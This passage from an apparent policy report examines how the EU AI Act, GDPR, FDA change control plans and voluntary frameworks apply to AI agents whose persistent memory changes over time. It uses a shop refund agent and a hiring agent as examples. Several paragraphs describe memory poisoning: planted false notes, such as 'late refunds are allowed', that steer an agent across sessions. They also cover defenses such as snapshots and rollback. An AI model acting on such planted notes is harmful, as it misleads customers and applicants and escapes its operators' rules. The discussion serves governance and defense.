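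Schnurr uses the example of a retailer to show how hard it can be to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. The retailer has a tool that was assessed for ranking outside applicants. Also using it to judge staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis, is likely to be a substantial modification. It is harder to say whether retraining the tool on the past year's applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or having the vendor install a new underlying model would count.

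Schnurr's list of changes that may alter a system's risk also includes added data sources, revised system prompts and unlearning. A company that removes someone's data from a hiring model to comply with data protection law may therefore have to check whether it has made a substantial modification.

A planned change to one system can also harm another. In Schnurr's hospital example, an update makes one system's risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. A second system, which uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, may then get worse even though nobody changed it. Agents that share a memory store could affect one another in the same way.

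### Logs, feedback loops and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not expressly require an entry for every memory write, or a link from each action to the records behind it. The hiring agent's log might show that it rejected an applicant in June but not that it relied on a summary from the previous November. The log entry for that summary could have been deleted by then.

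Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of biased feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence what it later learns from. For example, if the hiring agent learns from which new employees do well, and managers interview only the applicants it ranked highly, it will never receive evidence that it was wrong to reject someone.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance after release. If the system does not comply with the regulation, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to override or reverse its outputs. None of these articles requires the provider to keep an earlier version or to be able to remove a single memory write, so a provider could meet them by correcting the current version or switching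 it off.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models |
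| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The shop's refund agent must therefore already tell customers that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. The hiring agent's provider has another year before the rules on logging, feedback loops and human oversight apply. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that requires monitoring after release, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first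 providers need a plan.

Systems on the market before the high-risk rules apply are exempt from them until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Neither this exemption nor the recital that explains it mentions memory. A hiring agent that went on sale in November 2027 could accumulate years of notes and come to behave quite differently, and its provider could still argue that the design had never changed.

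The Omnibus names agents in a list of codes for the organizations that assess high-risk systems. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", and another covers systems that learn from their environment. The codes specify which systems an organization may assess and don't set rules for how those systems may change. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

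Different rules decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The shop's fine-tuning would fall far below that, and a memory write involves no training. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has examined a more direct approach, comparing a model's abilities or answers before and after a change. A similar comparison would suit agents better than a compute threshold, because an agent's memories can make it much less safe without changing its weights, as Shao and colleagues found.

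### Erasure under the GDPR

If the customer who wants her address deleted lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whatever the agent's level of risk. Article 17 gives her a right to erasure on several grounds, for example when the shop no longer needs the data. The shop normally has one month to respond. It must also tell anyone it gave the address to, such as the courier, about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Any company that stores the agent's memory for the shop must help with the request.

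The right covers personal data in any form, including the agent's note about the lost parcel and summaries that contain the address. There are exceptions. For example, if tax law requires the shop to keep invoices, it can keep the address on them, but that doesn't justify keeping the agent's note. The shop must also be able to show that it complies, which is difficult if it doesn't know what the agent derived from the address.

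Regulators have disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, so people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a developer processed data unlawfully to train a model, regulators can order the developer to erase that data or, if that is not possible, to erase the model itself where this is proportionate.

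The opinion does not specify how well an unlearning method has to work. Since compression or further training can restore information that unlearning seemed to have removed, the shop would need to test the model in the form it deploys. Keeping addresses out of the training data would be safer.

### The FDA's change control plans

Since late 2022, US law has allowed medical device manufacturers to get approval for future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may need a new review. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's nonbinding recommendations for these plans.

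A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes:

1. The planned modifications: what the manufacturer intends to change.
2. The method: how it will develop, test and release each change. This includes the data it will use and the results a change must achieve.
3. The impact assessment: the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the method controls the risks.

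A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of intensive care software that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting as many real emergencies. If an update passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new review. The manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. It has to go back to the FDA before offering this function, because the plan did not cover prediction. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new review.

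This approach fits an agent's weights and stored procedures fairly well when a developer releases new versions a few times a year, but it fits memory less well. The FDA expects a manufacturer to describe specific changes and test each one before release, but nobody can list in advance what an agent will write to memory. An agent also usually starts using a note as soon as it has saved it, which leaves no time to test it.

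A plan for memory could limit what the agent may write instead of predicting what it will write. The shop might let its agent save delivery preferences and product faults, but not permissions or refund rules. New notes that affect all customers could go into a separate copy of the memory until they pass a test. The plan would also need regular tests of the whole memory and a point at which the agent must stop using it, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations rose as ordinary content accumulated.

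### Voluntary guidance on agents

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organizations to monitor deployed systems, plan for recovery and change, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves wrongly. NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. The law firm Pillsbury describes an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers identity, security and how agents work together, with public comment deadlines in March and April 2026. In a January 2026 request for information, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked how far developers already use rollback to undo an agent's unwanted actions, but the request does not require them to provide it.

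OWASP published a list of ten security risks for agents on December 9, 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. One is "Memory and Context Poisoning", which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes as planting false knowledge that can affect an agent across sessions. A related OWASP software project, Agent Memory Guard, compares memory with a saved fingerprint, applies security rules when the agent reads or writes, and takes snapshots for rollback, according to AlgeriaTech News' *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*.

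These tools should help against tampering, but they would probably have missed M7, the outdated summary behind the kettle refund, because nobody had altered it.

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

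Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that the framework treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in the agent's risk. The framework also recommends giving agents only the tools and data they need, and checking for threats such as memory poisoning. Under this approach, the shop would treat a refund as riskier than a draft email, because it may never get the money back. Memory writes are harder to rate, because a developer can easily delete a new note but can't easily reverse the payments the agent has made because of it.

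### Whether every memory write is a change to the system

The AI Act does not specify whether a memory write changes the system or is just new data for it to process. When an order arrives in the shop's database, for example, the shop has not modified its software. The Act's definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also states that such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". One could therefore argue that writing to memory is part of how an agent normally works.

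But some notes act as instructions. If the agent saves "late refunds are allowed", the effect may be the same as if the developer had added that line to the system prompt, and Schnurr lists system prompt changes among those that can alter risk. Ding and colleagues argue that saved state can shape or authorize later actions, which supports this view.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on what it does, not on where it is stored. A note that a customer prefers evening deliveries does not affect whether the agent complies with the law, but a one-line note telling a hiring agent to prefer applicants without career breaks could make it discriminate.

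Schnurr argues that scrutiny should depend on risk, and that routine changes should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification because companies that fear a new assessment may put off improving their systems. This concern is reasonable, since the improvements include fixes for known faults. But the argument also suits large technology companies, and the paper was published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says the views are the author's own.

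If the shop reviewed its agent's writes according to risk, delivery preferences could need no review, policy summaries could wait for an automatic test, and changes to refund limits could need a manager's approval. But a person or program would have to sort the writes correctly, and M7 would have looked like a routine summary of old tickets. Many harmless-looking notes can also add up to a serious change. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but notes that this would make compliance more expensive.

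Recording every write in the same way avoids having to predict which ones will matter. If the shop's agent makes 1,000 writes a day, records of the size that Shah and Kathrotia measured would take up about 190 MB a year, which costs almost nothing to store. Reviewing and testing the writes costs far more:

| Policy for 1,000 writes a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Record every write | About 0.5 MB of storage |
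| Have a person read each one for a minute | About 17 hours of work |
| Run 40 test requests after every write | 40,000 test requests |
| Run 40 test requests after every 200 writes | 200 test requests |

Uniform records also create a privacy problem, because many will contain personal data that the shop has to protect and may have to erase. A complete record does not prevent harm if nobody looks at it until a customer complains.

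The shop can combine the two approaches by recording every write, holding back the riskier ones for review and periodically testing the whole memory. Treating each write as a possible reason for a new conformity assessment would be far too expensive. But a legal duty to record every write would be reasonable for the hiring agent, even if the shop were free to decide whether to record its refund agent's writes. A rejected applicant has no way of knowing that the agent relied on a bad note, whereas a customer can usually tell that a refund is wrong.
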